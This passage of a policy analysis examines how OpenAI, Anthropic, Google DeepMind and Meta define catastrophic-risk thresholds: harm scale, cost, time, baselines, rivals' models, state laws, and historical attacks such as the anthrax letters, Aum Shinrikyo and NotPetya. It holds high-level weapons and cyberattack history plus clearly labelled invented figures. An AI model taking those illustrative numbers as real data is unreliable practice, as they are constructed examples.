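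DeepMind uses adjectives to describe the scale of harm. Since April 2026 it has had two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for "severe" harm and a lower one for harm that is "significant but not severe". The glossary repeats these words without giving figures. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the lower level because it lets DeepMind act before a risk becomes severe. The reviewer also complained that DeepMind had not explained the difference between "severe" and "significant" harm, which is all that separates the two levels. The difference matters because DeepMind has to add a safety case only at the higher level.

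| Document | People harmed | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "Catastrophic", no figure | "Catastrophic", no figure |
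| Google DeepMind | "Severe" or "significant", no figure | "Severe" or "significant", no figure |
| Meta, cyberattacks | "Large-scale casualties", no figure | "Significant", no figure |

DeepMind's higher level adds another complication by referring to additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm done by a success. Suppose that two groups each attempt an attack that would kill 5,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected harm is 100 deaths. If a model raises each group's chance to 3%, the expected harm rises by 200 deaths, to 300.

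Suppose "severe" means at least 1,000 deaths. If the increase itself has to be severe, an increase of 200 deaths is too small. If the attack has to be severe and the model only has to make it more likely, the threshold is met. DeepMind's wording allows both readings. Neither requires the outcome to be new, and in this example it isn't, since people could already attempt the attack and sometimes succeed.

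Most companies leave probability out of their definitions, with good reason. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses limits that combine the likelihood of a harm with its size, like those aviation regulators use for crashes. It describes them as the most direct way to control risk but very hard to apply to AI, because there is little historical data and nobody knows all the ways things could go wrong.

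Setting a lower figure for harm can make a "net new" test less cautious, because the test excludes harm that the actor could already cause without AI. Suppose a group could kill at most 200 people without AI and at most 3,000 with it. If the scenario requires more than 50 deaths, the group can already do that, so the outcome is not net new. If it requires more than 1,000, the outcome is net new. If it requires more than 5,000, the group can't manage it even with AI. An assessor who wants to find out what a model changes should therefore try several scales, not just the lowest.

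### The cost

Of the four companies' scenarios, only Meta's cyber scenarios compare the cost of an attack. In 2025, Meta compared it with the black-market price of a break-in. In 2026, Meta replaced that benchmark with what "is feasible within the ecosystem absent Frontier AI capabilities".

For attacks that criminals sell, an investigator can look up the black-market price that buyers actually pay. This price shows what an attack costs someone who has money but no skill. But it includes the seller's profit and some compensation for the risk of arrest, so it is higher than the cost of carrying out the attack. Sellers can also use AI themselves, in which case the price no longer shows what the attack would cost without it.

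The 2026 wording removes the effect of AI from the comparison. The assessor therefore has to estimate what an attack would cost without AI, a cost that may no longer exist anywhere because many attackers now use AI. The wording also leaves open whose costs count. Suppose a gang spends $60,000 on a break-in and sells it for $150,000, and a new model lets a customer do the job alone for $100,000. The customer saves a third of the black-market price. But if "the ecosystem" includes the gang, the attack was already feasible for $60,000, so the model has not lowered the cost.

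This is a weakness because the customer in the example no longer needs the gang. Meta's description of the outcome would cover that, since it includes lowering the barrier to an attack as well as reducing its cost, but Meta does not mention barriers in the scenario it tests. Naming the actor would solve the problem because the assessor would then compare the customer's costs with and without the model.

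Neither version puts a number on "significantly less", a phrase Meta uses in all three of its 2026 cyber scenarios.

Some thresholds specify costs that developers bear themselves. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for its models to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. DeepMind has a similar threshold that requires "approximately comparable" costs. Companies know what they pay their researchers, but criminals' budgets are not public. An assessor can still pick a figure for them, as long as they state it before the test and explain where it came from.

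### The time

The phrase in Meta's 2026 scenarios is "cost and/or time", so a saving in either is enough. An attack that used to take 40 days and $60,000 would qualify if a model cut the time to two days, even if the cost rose to $90,000. This is sensible, because a faster attack gives the victim less time to notice and respond. Assessors have to measure both, because a model that does not reduce one may greatly reduce the other.

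One of these scenarios does contain a number. It covers flaws in popular software that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. The month describes how hard the task is, but Meta doesn't say how much faster the AI has to be or how large the team is. Without a team size, a task that takes two experts 30 days (60 person-days) counts, while one that takes twenty experts ten days (200 person-days) doesn't, although it requires more than three times as much work.

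The thresholds for weapons have no deadline. Meta comes closest, with a scenario in which a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" work on a novel biological agent, but it does not say by how much. OpenAI compares a novice with the model to one with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and it sets no time limit for either. Over ten years, a determined novice could earn a doctorate. A deadline of, say, one year would keep the actor a novice throughout.

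As with cost, the companies are more exact about time when they describe their own work. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold can be met when AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. Anthropic has had to revise this definition twice since February 2026, the first time because "double" was ambiguous, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even so, stating a number makes disagreements about a threshold more specific.

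### A vague scenario made testable

"AI helps criminals attack a company" fixes none of the four parameters. A version that somebody could test might read as follows:

*Three people with basic computing training and no criminal contacts break into a company of 10,000 employees with typical security for its size. They cause at least $1 billion in losses, spend no more than $20,000 and finish within 30 days.*

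The scale comes from OpenAI's governance framework, and the typical level of security comes from Meta's scenario. The budget is an invented figure for what three people might raise from their savings. It must cover tools, hired help and access to AI, but not the value of their own time. The deadline is also a choice, and another assessor could defend 60 days. The scenario also needs a pass mark, such as one group in ten succeeding, because a single lucky attempt would prove little. Testers would run the scenario against a simulated company and estimate the losses.

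This example changes only the attackers and keeps the company, losses, budget and deadline the same. The figures below are invented and show the least each attacker would need.

| Actor | Without AI | With AI | Within $20,000 and 30 days? | Net new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people with basic computing training | $300,000 and 8 months | $15,000 and 25 days | Only with AI | Yes |
| An experienced criminal group | $18,000 and 28 days | $6,000 and 9 days | With or without AI | No |
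| One person with no computing training | $500,000 and 14 months | $70,000 and 4 months | Neither way | No |

Only the three people with basic training become able to carry out the attack within the limits. The experienced group saves two-thirds of its money and time, but it could already do this. The untrained person saves $430,000, the most of anyone in the table, but still cannot carry out the attack. A developer that tested the model only with experienced criminals would correctly report that the outcome was not net new for them, but would miss the people who had just become able to achieve it.

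## Choosing the baseline and keeping it current

In the break-in example, three people with basic training needed $300,000 and eight months without AI. To estimate such figures, an assessor has to decide which tools the three would have used instead. These could be the software and websites of 2021, today's software and websites, or today's plus every AI model already on the market.

A frozen baseline includes only the tools available to the actor at a past date, while a moving baseline includes whatever the actor could get on the day of the test. The invented figures below show how often a group of novices would complete a difficult project with different sets of tools. A new model raises their success rate to 33%.

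| What the novices have without the new model | Success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 5% | 28 points |
| Today's tools, but no AI | 8% | 25 points |
| Today's tools and the best AI models of 2023 | 20% | 13 points |
| Today's tools and last year's AI models | 30% | 3 points |

If the developer counts 10 points as significant, the new model's help is significant against every baseline except last year's AI models, even though the model and the novices are the same in each comparison.

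The 3-point figure is still useful because it shows that withholding the new model would protect few people as long as last year's models remain available. But it doesn't measure how much more novices can do now than in 2021. A developer therefore needs a frozen baseline to judge how dangerous a model is, and a moving one to judge what a particular release would change. A small uplift over last year's models does not show that the new model is safe.

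### The baselines companies use

| Company and use | What people have without the model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known weapons | Unlimited access to the tools of the time | 2021 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | What its own researchers had | 2024 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | For example, the best AI models of the time | 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, misuse thresholds | Anything except generative AI | None |
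| Meta, "net new" test | Existing tools, but no general-purpose AI | None |
| Meta, uplift studies | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | None |

OpenAI's 2021 date keeps later AI models out of the baseline, but other things have changed since then too. In the invented figures, the novices' success rate without AI rose from 5% to 8%, perhaps because equipment became cheaper or more courses went online. With a 2021 baseline, the assessor also attributes those three percentage points to the new model, and the error is likely to grow every year.

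A fair comparison would also use tools and targets from the same period. OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which applies to cyberattacks as well as weapons, gives 2021 as an example of a date for the baseline tools. Software makers have since fixed many of the flaws that attackers used in 2021, so an attacker with that year's tools would do badly against today's software. Compared with that attacker, a new model would look more helpful than it is.

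OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mixes a moving baseline with a frozen one. The lowest tier for weapons includes models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, with no date specified. The middle tier again uses 2021 as the baseline. Since search engines now answer many questions with AI, a model could add little to a current search engine but a great deal to the tools of 2021, so it would fit both tiers. It should probably be placed in the higher one. OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework, which uses the 2021 date, was still the foundation of its approach.

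For self-improvement, OpenAI compares what its researchers can do now with what they could do in 2024. Researchers were already using AI to write code by then, so the baseline includes some AI help. It suits a threshold about acceleration, and the company has records of how its staff worked that year. But researchers who joined later never worked under 2024 conditions, so OpenAI can only estimate what they would have achieved.

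Anthropic's 2023 date puts that year's chatbots in the baseline, so a new model's help counts only where it goes beyond theirs. This probably makes little difference for novel weapons, since the models of 2023 were far from replacing a world-leading specialist. It would matter more for known weapons, where the actor has a basic technical background and could have learned a lot from an early chatbot. Anthropic gives the date only as an example in a footnote on novel weapons and sets no baseline for known ones.

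In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified the baseline for its threshold on automated AI research. It could compare the current pace of AI progress with the past pace, or with today's pace if researchers had no AI tools. Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year, but the remaining problems are harder, so researchers would now manage only 4 units without AI and still manage 10 with it. AI has multiplied progress by 2.5, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that such a case would not meet the threshold, because the trend might well continue without speeding up.

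Comparing with the past makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it would be a mistake for a weapons threshold. If new controls made an attack harder and AI made it easier by the same amount, the comparison would show no change, even though attackers would be succeeding only because of AI.

### Removing AI from today's world

Under Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds and Meta's "net new" test, the baseline is the present world without AI, rather than the world at a fixed date. This avoids crediting a model with the effects of cheaper equipment or better courses, but such a world no longer exists and is hard to recreate in a test.

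Taking away people's chatbots is no longer enough to create a baseline without AI when search engines write their own answers and laboratory software has AI built in. An assessor would also have to find a search engine without AI answers, use older versions of the software, and deal with web pages that AI wrote. Participants would still remember what chatbots had taught them. Researchers running experiments with control groups have the same problem. One remedy is to use an archive of web pages and software from before a certain date, but this has the same faults as any other frozen baseline.

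If the group working without the model accidentally has access to other AI, it does better than it would with no AI, and the measured uplift is too small. This makes a dangerous model look safer than it is. An assessor who can't keep AI out should at least report which AI features the participants had and treat the measured uplift as a minimum.

AI can also raise a baseline that excludes AI. Suppose somebody uses a model to write a useful program and puts it online, where anyone can run it without AI. Under Meta's wording, the program seems to be an "existing tool", so it would count toward the baseline.

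Meta uses different baselines at different stages, which adds to the difficulty. It excludes general-purpose AI from the baseline when deciding which dangers to cover. But in its glossary, Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, and its examples of those resources include existing AI models. Under the invented figures, Meta could list a danger because AI gives novices 25 extra points, then measure an uplift of 3 points in a study and conclude that its own model contributes little.

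The cyber scenarios compare an attack with what is feasible without "Frontier AI", which is another baseline. Meta's glossary defines that term as a highly capable model that Meta is developing for deployment. Read literally, the baseline would therefore include anything attackers could do with rivals' models. Meta probably means advanced AI in general, but a checker should ask Meta to confirm this.

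### Public information in law

California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks. Both laws exclude some risks posed by information that is already public.

Under the California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), catastrophic risk does not include a risk from information that a model provides if the public can already get that information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, like those behind chatbots. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the exclusion among exemptions that legislators added by amendment.

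New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, contains the same exclusion in the same words. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on 27 March that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the bill. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

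The legal baseline changes over time, because neither law sets a cutoff date for public information. If somebody publishes a new handbook next year, the exclusion will from then on cover a model that repeats it. But a developer can't exclude a risk under either law by pointing out that another company's model gives the same answer.

Neither law explains how far back to trace information to its source. If somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, a developer might argue that the source is now the website, while a regulator might reply that it is still the chatbot.

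The exclusion also covers only information. Both laws treat a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as a possible catastrophic risk. Because the harm there comes from what the model does, a developer could not avoid that category by showing that descriptions of similar attacks are already online. The exclusion matters most for weapons, where the laws address "expert-level assistance".

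Much of that assistance may consist of public facts that a model has collected and explained. Suppose the instructions for restoring an old aircraft engine are spread over twelve manuals in three languages. A model that reproduces a page of one manual gives the user something already public in a similar form. Another model combines all twelve into a single plan, explains it to a beginner and works out why the beginner's engine will not start. Nobody has published that plan or diagnosis, although every fact the model used is public.

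The exclusion is better read as not covering the plan or the diagnosis. The word "form" would have little purpose if the exclusion applied whenever the underlying facts were public. Experts also work largely from published knowledge, so excluding everything built from public facts would leave very little expert assistance for the laws to cover. However, neither law defines "substantially similar", and a developer could argue that a good textbook already gathers and explains the same material. To settle that argument, an assessor would have to compare the model's answers, including any about a user's particular problem, with the best public source.

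OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Frontier Governance Framework. Its examples for the lowest weapons tier include a model that gathers public information within separate fields. Those for the middle tier include a model whose help resembles a conversation with an expert and would be hard for a non-specialist to find online. OpenAI therefore treats collecting facts and explaining them as different amounts of help, though one company's tiers do not settle what the law means.

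The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI compares a model with others on the market for a narrow purpose. A developer does not have to apply the Code's security commitment to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, because thieves would gain little from stealing it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as the company's public summary under the Code, also lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among its sources for assessing risk. A developer can use those sources to learn what AI can do without treating its own model as less risky because of the risks its rivals have created.

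### Rivals' models as part of the baseline

Some developers' own frameworks go further than the two state laws by letting the company take rivals' models into account. They do this through marginal risk, the risk a release adds to existing risk, which includes the risk from other available AI models.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for comparing the risks of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models and existing technology, such as web search. They found that research at the time was insufficient to show how much risk open models added. Developers now apply the same reasoning to each other's releases.

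Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The Preparedness Framework attaches conditions to this. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards if it meets three conditions:

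- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The condition on overall risk becomes easier to meet once the rival has released its model, because much of the harm may then be possible anyway. The condition on staying more protective is also easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. The public acknowledgement may therefore be the most useful of the three, since outsiders can at least see that OpenAI has changed its requirements and ask why.

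OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the three conditions to that judgement, but OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so anyone checking can look there for arguments that rely on a competitor.

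Google DeepMind has a similar clause with fewer conditions. After a model reaches a misuse threshold, DeepMind may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. DeepMind does not promise to announce when it relies on this argument. For models that reach its AI research thresholds, DeepMind does not list rivals' capabilities among its release considerations, although it can still compare security measures.

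DeepMind's framework therefore uses both kinds of baseline. DeepMind judges whether a model reaches a misuse threshold by comparing it with a baseline that excludes generative AI. It considers rivals' models only afterward, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This order is good because a rival's release can then affect what DeepMind does about a dangerous model without changing the finding that the model is dangerous.

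### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic's policy has taken rival developers into account since 2023, but at first only in very narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company could originally loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version of the policy covered a much more ordinary case. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then also press the US government to act.

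In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the industry. It dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Existing safeguards stayed, including protections against misuse for weapons, but some stronger future ones became recommendations. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them, whereas it now promises less and will do more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

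Version 3.4 of the policy has rules for both situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay development or release.

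Anthropic also restricts its use of the marginal risk argument. When the risk from the whole industry is high and the company justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

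Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. Other developers should make the same promise, because it prevents a report from giving the 3-point uplift over last year's models without the 28-point uplift over 2021 tools.

### The case for these clauses and the race to the bottom

If a rival's unprotected model already gives attackers everything they need, restricting a similar model inconveniences its legitimate users and stops few attacks. DeepMind makes the related point that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

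Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible, though it also suits a company that wants to keep releasing models, and it depends on how much good the company would do by staying in the lead.

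The main objection is that these clauses allow a race to the bottom. Suppose four developers rate the strength of their safeguards from 0 to 10. Three are at 8, and the fourth releases a dangerous model at 3. If the other three all have OpenAI's clause and meet its other conditions, they can each halve their safeguards to 4 and still be more protective than the fourth, as the clause requires. A clause without that requirement would let them drop to 3.

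Companies can also use each other's models as excuses. If two companies have equally dangerous models on the market, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would change nothing, because attackers would use the other. By that reasoning, neither company is responsible for any of the risk, even though withdrawing both models would remove all of it. Marginal risk is a poor measure of responsibility here because it treats the other company's decision as fixed. The two companies could agree to act together, or a regulator could require them to.

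A second, similar model can add risk even if the first stays on the market. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on each model, and the chances are independent, the attacker has a 19% chance of getting past at least one. An assessor who treats the second model as harmless because the first exists would miss almost half of that risk. The second model would also remain available if the first company improved its safeguards or withdrew its model.

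Williams and Freund also worry that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the exception for rivals, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They concluded that dropping the promise openly was better than keeping one the company would not follow. But any developer that can justify a release by its small marginal risk has the same incentive, including Anthropic under its current policy. Anthropic's disclosure rules make the argument easier to examine, but as Williams and Freund point out, the new arrangements still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

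They also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. They argued that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Pushing for regulation is a fair test of whether a developer believes its own argument, because a company that says it can't act alone has good reason to support rules that bind everyone.

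### How small increases add up

A moving baseline can also fail when every developer is honest and every measurement is correct. Suppose a company may release a model without further safeguards if it raises risk by no more than 25% over the previous model. If the risk starts at 100 and the company releases five models, each 20% riskier than the one before, every model passes the test, but the risk from the fifth is about 249.

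| Release | Risk | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 144 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 173 | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 207 | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 249 | 20% | 149% |

Every release passes the 25% test, but together the five multiply the risk by 1.2⁵, or about 2.49. If the baseline had been frozen at the start, the second release would have failed. The moving baseline also allows each increase to be larger than the last, so the first release adds 20 units of risk and the fifth adds 41.

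If each release raises the risk by a proportion g, n releases multiply it by (1 + g)ⁿ. Five releases that each added the full 25% would multiply the risk by about 3.05. To keep the total increase over five releases below 25%, the company would have to limit each release's increase to about 4.6%.

Competition makes the total grow faster. If several companies compare their models with the most dangerous one on the market, each company's release raises the baseline for the others. Ten releases that each added 20% would multiply the risk by about 6.2, even if no company released more than a few of the models. Frequent releases have the same effect within one company. Two successive models that each added 20% would pass the test, although together they would add 44%, which would fail if a single model added it. OpenAI was already reporting in 2025 that it could release better models more often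 than ever, so this could happen without anyone splitting releases on purpose.

The figures are only an illustration. Better safeguards could offset some of the increase, and real risk does not rise by a fixed percentage with each model. But a moving baseline gives the developer no way to notice if the total has become too large, because the test compares each model only with the previous release.

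DeepMind partly addresses this by comparing an updated model with the last version that had a full assessment, even if it has released others since, to decide whether the update needs one too. In the example, if only the starting model had a full assessment, the company would compare the second release with the starting model and find a 44% increase. The full assessment then uses the baseline without generative AI, so earlier AI models don't make the new one look less dangerous.

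Meta's rule is less clear, because Meta does not explain whether several small changes count together. It requires a new report when changes materially increase dangerous capabilities. A modification that is not "material" inherits the original model's rating, even if it increases such a capability. A checker should ask for the total change since the last full report.

A developer can keep its baseline current and still measure AI's total uplift. For example, it can update the non-AI tools each year, continue to exclude AI, and publish results against both the old and new baselines whenever it makes a change. If novices' success rate without AI has risen from 5% to 8%, readers can then see that 3 points of the apparent uplift came from better tools and 25 from AI.

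## Using past attacks to establish who can already do what

An assessor using OpenAI's baseline needs to know what people could do without recent AI. Those conditions are hard to recreate in a test, but every attack before 2021 shows what somebody managed with the tools of the time. Four well-documented cases involve very different actors: the anthrax letters of 2001, the weapons programmes of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme and the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017.

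### What to record

For each case, an assessor should record who the attackers were, what skills they had, what they spent, how long they took and how much harm they did. A good threat scenario includes the same details, so the assessor can compare the two.

The record should also include what kept the attack from being worse. Attackers may kill the same number of people because they lacked skill, because the police caught them or because they never wanted more victims. A model might have helped the unskilled attackers a great deal, but it would have made no difference to those who had already done what they wanted.

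The assessor will not be able to fill in every entry and should leave the unknown ones blank, because a guessed budget in a table soon looks like a fact.

A successful attack adds a case to W, the set of cases that people can achieve without AI. It also adds easier versions of that case, in which the attackers have better training, more money or more time, or do less harm. It doesn't add harder versions. If a professional baker makes a wedding cake in two days for $300, another professional with three days and $400 can probably make one too, but that isn't evidence of what someone who has never baked can do.

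If a well-equipped group fails, a worse-equipped group would probably fail too, but this inference is weak because the first group may just have been careless. Often neither of two actors is clearly better equipped. For example, a rich cult with few scientists and a lone scientist with a government laboratory each have something the other lacks, so the success of one is poor evidence that the other could succeed.

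An assessor can therefore ask whether each case proves that some actor could carry out such an attack, that a novice could, or that someone could do it on a catastrophic scale. A case that proves one of these claims may not help prove the others.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes containing anthrax to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

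The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) names Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases, as the sole attacker. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. According to the department, he was one of the very few researchers in the country with the knowledge and ability to make the material. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he killed himself in July 2008, so the case never went to trial.

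At the FBI's request, the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the science behind the investigation. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with a flask in Ivins's care being the source but did not rule out others, and the Justice Department had overstated the link. The council took no position on his guilt and did not examine the rest of the case, such as his unusual late hours in the laboratory before each mailing.

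More importantly for a baseline, they saw no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time involved. They thought the preparation could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months.

| Entry | The anthrax letters | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A government scientist acting alone | The Justice Department's conclusion, never tested at trial |
| Skills | More than 20 years of specialist work | Clear for Ivins, unknown if the attacker was someone else |
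| Money | Unknown | No estimate |
| Time | Days to months | No scientific basis for a closer figure |
| Result | 5 dead, 17 ill | Firm |
| What limited the harm | Few letters, medical treatment, perhaps the motive | Partly inference |

If Ivins was the attacker, his employer had already paid for the building, the equipment and his training. An assessor who filled in the blank for money with only what Ivins himself spent would record little more than the postage, far less than an outsider would have needed to spend.

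The motive is relevant to the last entry. According to the US Department of Justice, Ivins feared that his vaccine programme was about to close, and the attacks revived it. Somebody with that aim needed public alarm, not thousands of deaths. If this is right, he may have been able to harm more than 22 people, though it does not follow that he could have harmed thousands. About 10,000 people at risk also took antibiotics as a precaution, which may have kept the number of victims down.

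The letters therefore prove only that some actor could carry out a biological attack without AI, whoever sent them. If the Justice Department is right, the attacker was a leading specialist, and if it is wrong, nobody knows how much training the attacker had. In either case, the letters are not evidence of what novices can do. The commenter who used them to argue that biological weapons were already possible was right that someone could carry out a small attack. A developer that cited them to show that novices could already do the same would be mistaken.

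### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s and became a cult that wanted to bring about the apocalypse. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

The cult had also tried biological weapons, but outsiders knew much less about that. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical programme because it was the one that hurt people. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, filled part of the gap through interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. A second edition in 2012 added new analysis. Philipp Bleek, a weapons proliferation specialist who had worked on the early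 stages of the study, set out its findings on the biological programme. Many of the details come from former members, some on death row, recalling events from about 20 years earlier, so an assessor should treat these details with some caution.

By 1995 Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it hoped were biological weapons in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to have fallen ill.

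The chemical and biological programmes had the same leaders, similar funding and the same wish to kill, so their different results probably came from the weapons or the people working on them. Danzig thought both contributed. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he explains that biological work requires a feel that people get only from laboratory practice, while a properly trained chemist can rely much more on written instructions. Bleek also stresses this practical knowledge, which the head of the biological programme lacked.

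This is a reason to keep separate baselines for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI puts both in one category and uses its biological tests as indicators for the whole category, because biological weapons could do more harm. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but if people need less help with chemical weapons, a model could give novices enough help with those first, and a biological test might not detect it.

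Aum's chemical attack proves that a rich, organised group could kill and injure people on a large scale without a state's help. The cult had scientifically trained staff and its own production facilities, so the attack doesn't prove that a novice could do the same.

The biological failure is harder to interpret. Bleek attributes it as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. The cult lost interest in things quickly and often neglected technical problems. In 1990 it dismantled its weapons facilities after the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, apparently because it expected a raid. But Bleek also thinks the cult would have faced several other problems even if it had solved the one that probably defeated it.

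*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats the cult's nuclear and chemical programmes as complex engineering projects. This helps in setting a baseline because an engineering project can fail through poor management even when the staff have the right knowledge. An AI model that only answered scientific questions would not have fixed all of Aum's problems, but one that could also plan and check the work might have fixed more of them.

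Aum also resembles the well-resourced team in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The cult had the money and one man with some doctoral training, though probably not of the standard Anthropic has in mind, but it could not make even a known biological weapon work. An experienced laboratory scientist might have helped Aum a great deal, so a model could have done the same while remaining far less capable than the world-leading specialist in Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic would have to rely on its lower threshold, for known weapons, to identify such a model.

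### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union had almost everything Aum lacked. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the programme to 1928. At the end of 1971, months before signing the treaty that banned such weapons, the country's leaders approved a massive expansion. The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a large test site. Some of its plants could have begun making thousands of tons of material within a year of an order to prepare for war. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme's nominally civilian branch had between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens.

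The Soviet programme led to no known attack, so an assessor has to infer the possible harm from what it could produce and had tested. This inference is fairly safe for known weapons. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them by 1990. The aircraft that would have carried the weapons could reach Europe and China but not the mainland United States.

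The Soviet programme is much weaker evidence about novel weapons. Soviet scientists spent almost two decades trying to improve on natural diseases with new genetic methods. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a review of a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes several of these projects as unlike anything in other national programmes. Yet the stockpiles of 1990 contained only unmodified strains. An assessor can cite the programme to show that a state could prepare for catastrophic attacks with known weapons, but not to show that anyone had a stock of new ones.

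Meta's scenario for known weapons of high impact involves a well-resourced, highly skilled group, and Meta considers both state and non-state attackers. If the group can be a state, the Soviet Union probably had the ability decades ago, so Meta could call the outcome net new only because of a lower cost or a shorter time. If the group can't be a state, the Soviet record provides very little evidence of what it could do, because no private organisation has had 40 facilities and a thousand experts.

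Secrecy makes any baseline for states uncertain. According to FAS, a senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed a programme ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated. A baseline built on those estimates would have been far too low. In 2014, Leitenberg reported that three Russian military laboratories remained closed to outsiders and that nobody could tell whether offensive work continued there. Assessors would therefore do best to treat what historians have established about a state's capabilities as a minimum.

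### NotPetya

The malicious software NotPetya first hit computers in Ukraine in June 2017, then spread to companies around the world. In February 2018, the British government blamed the Russian government and "specifically the Russian military", as DW reported. The White House blamed the Russian military the same day, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Russia rejected the accusation.

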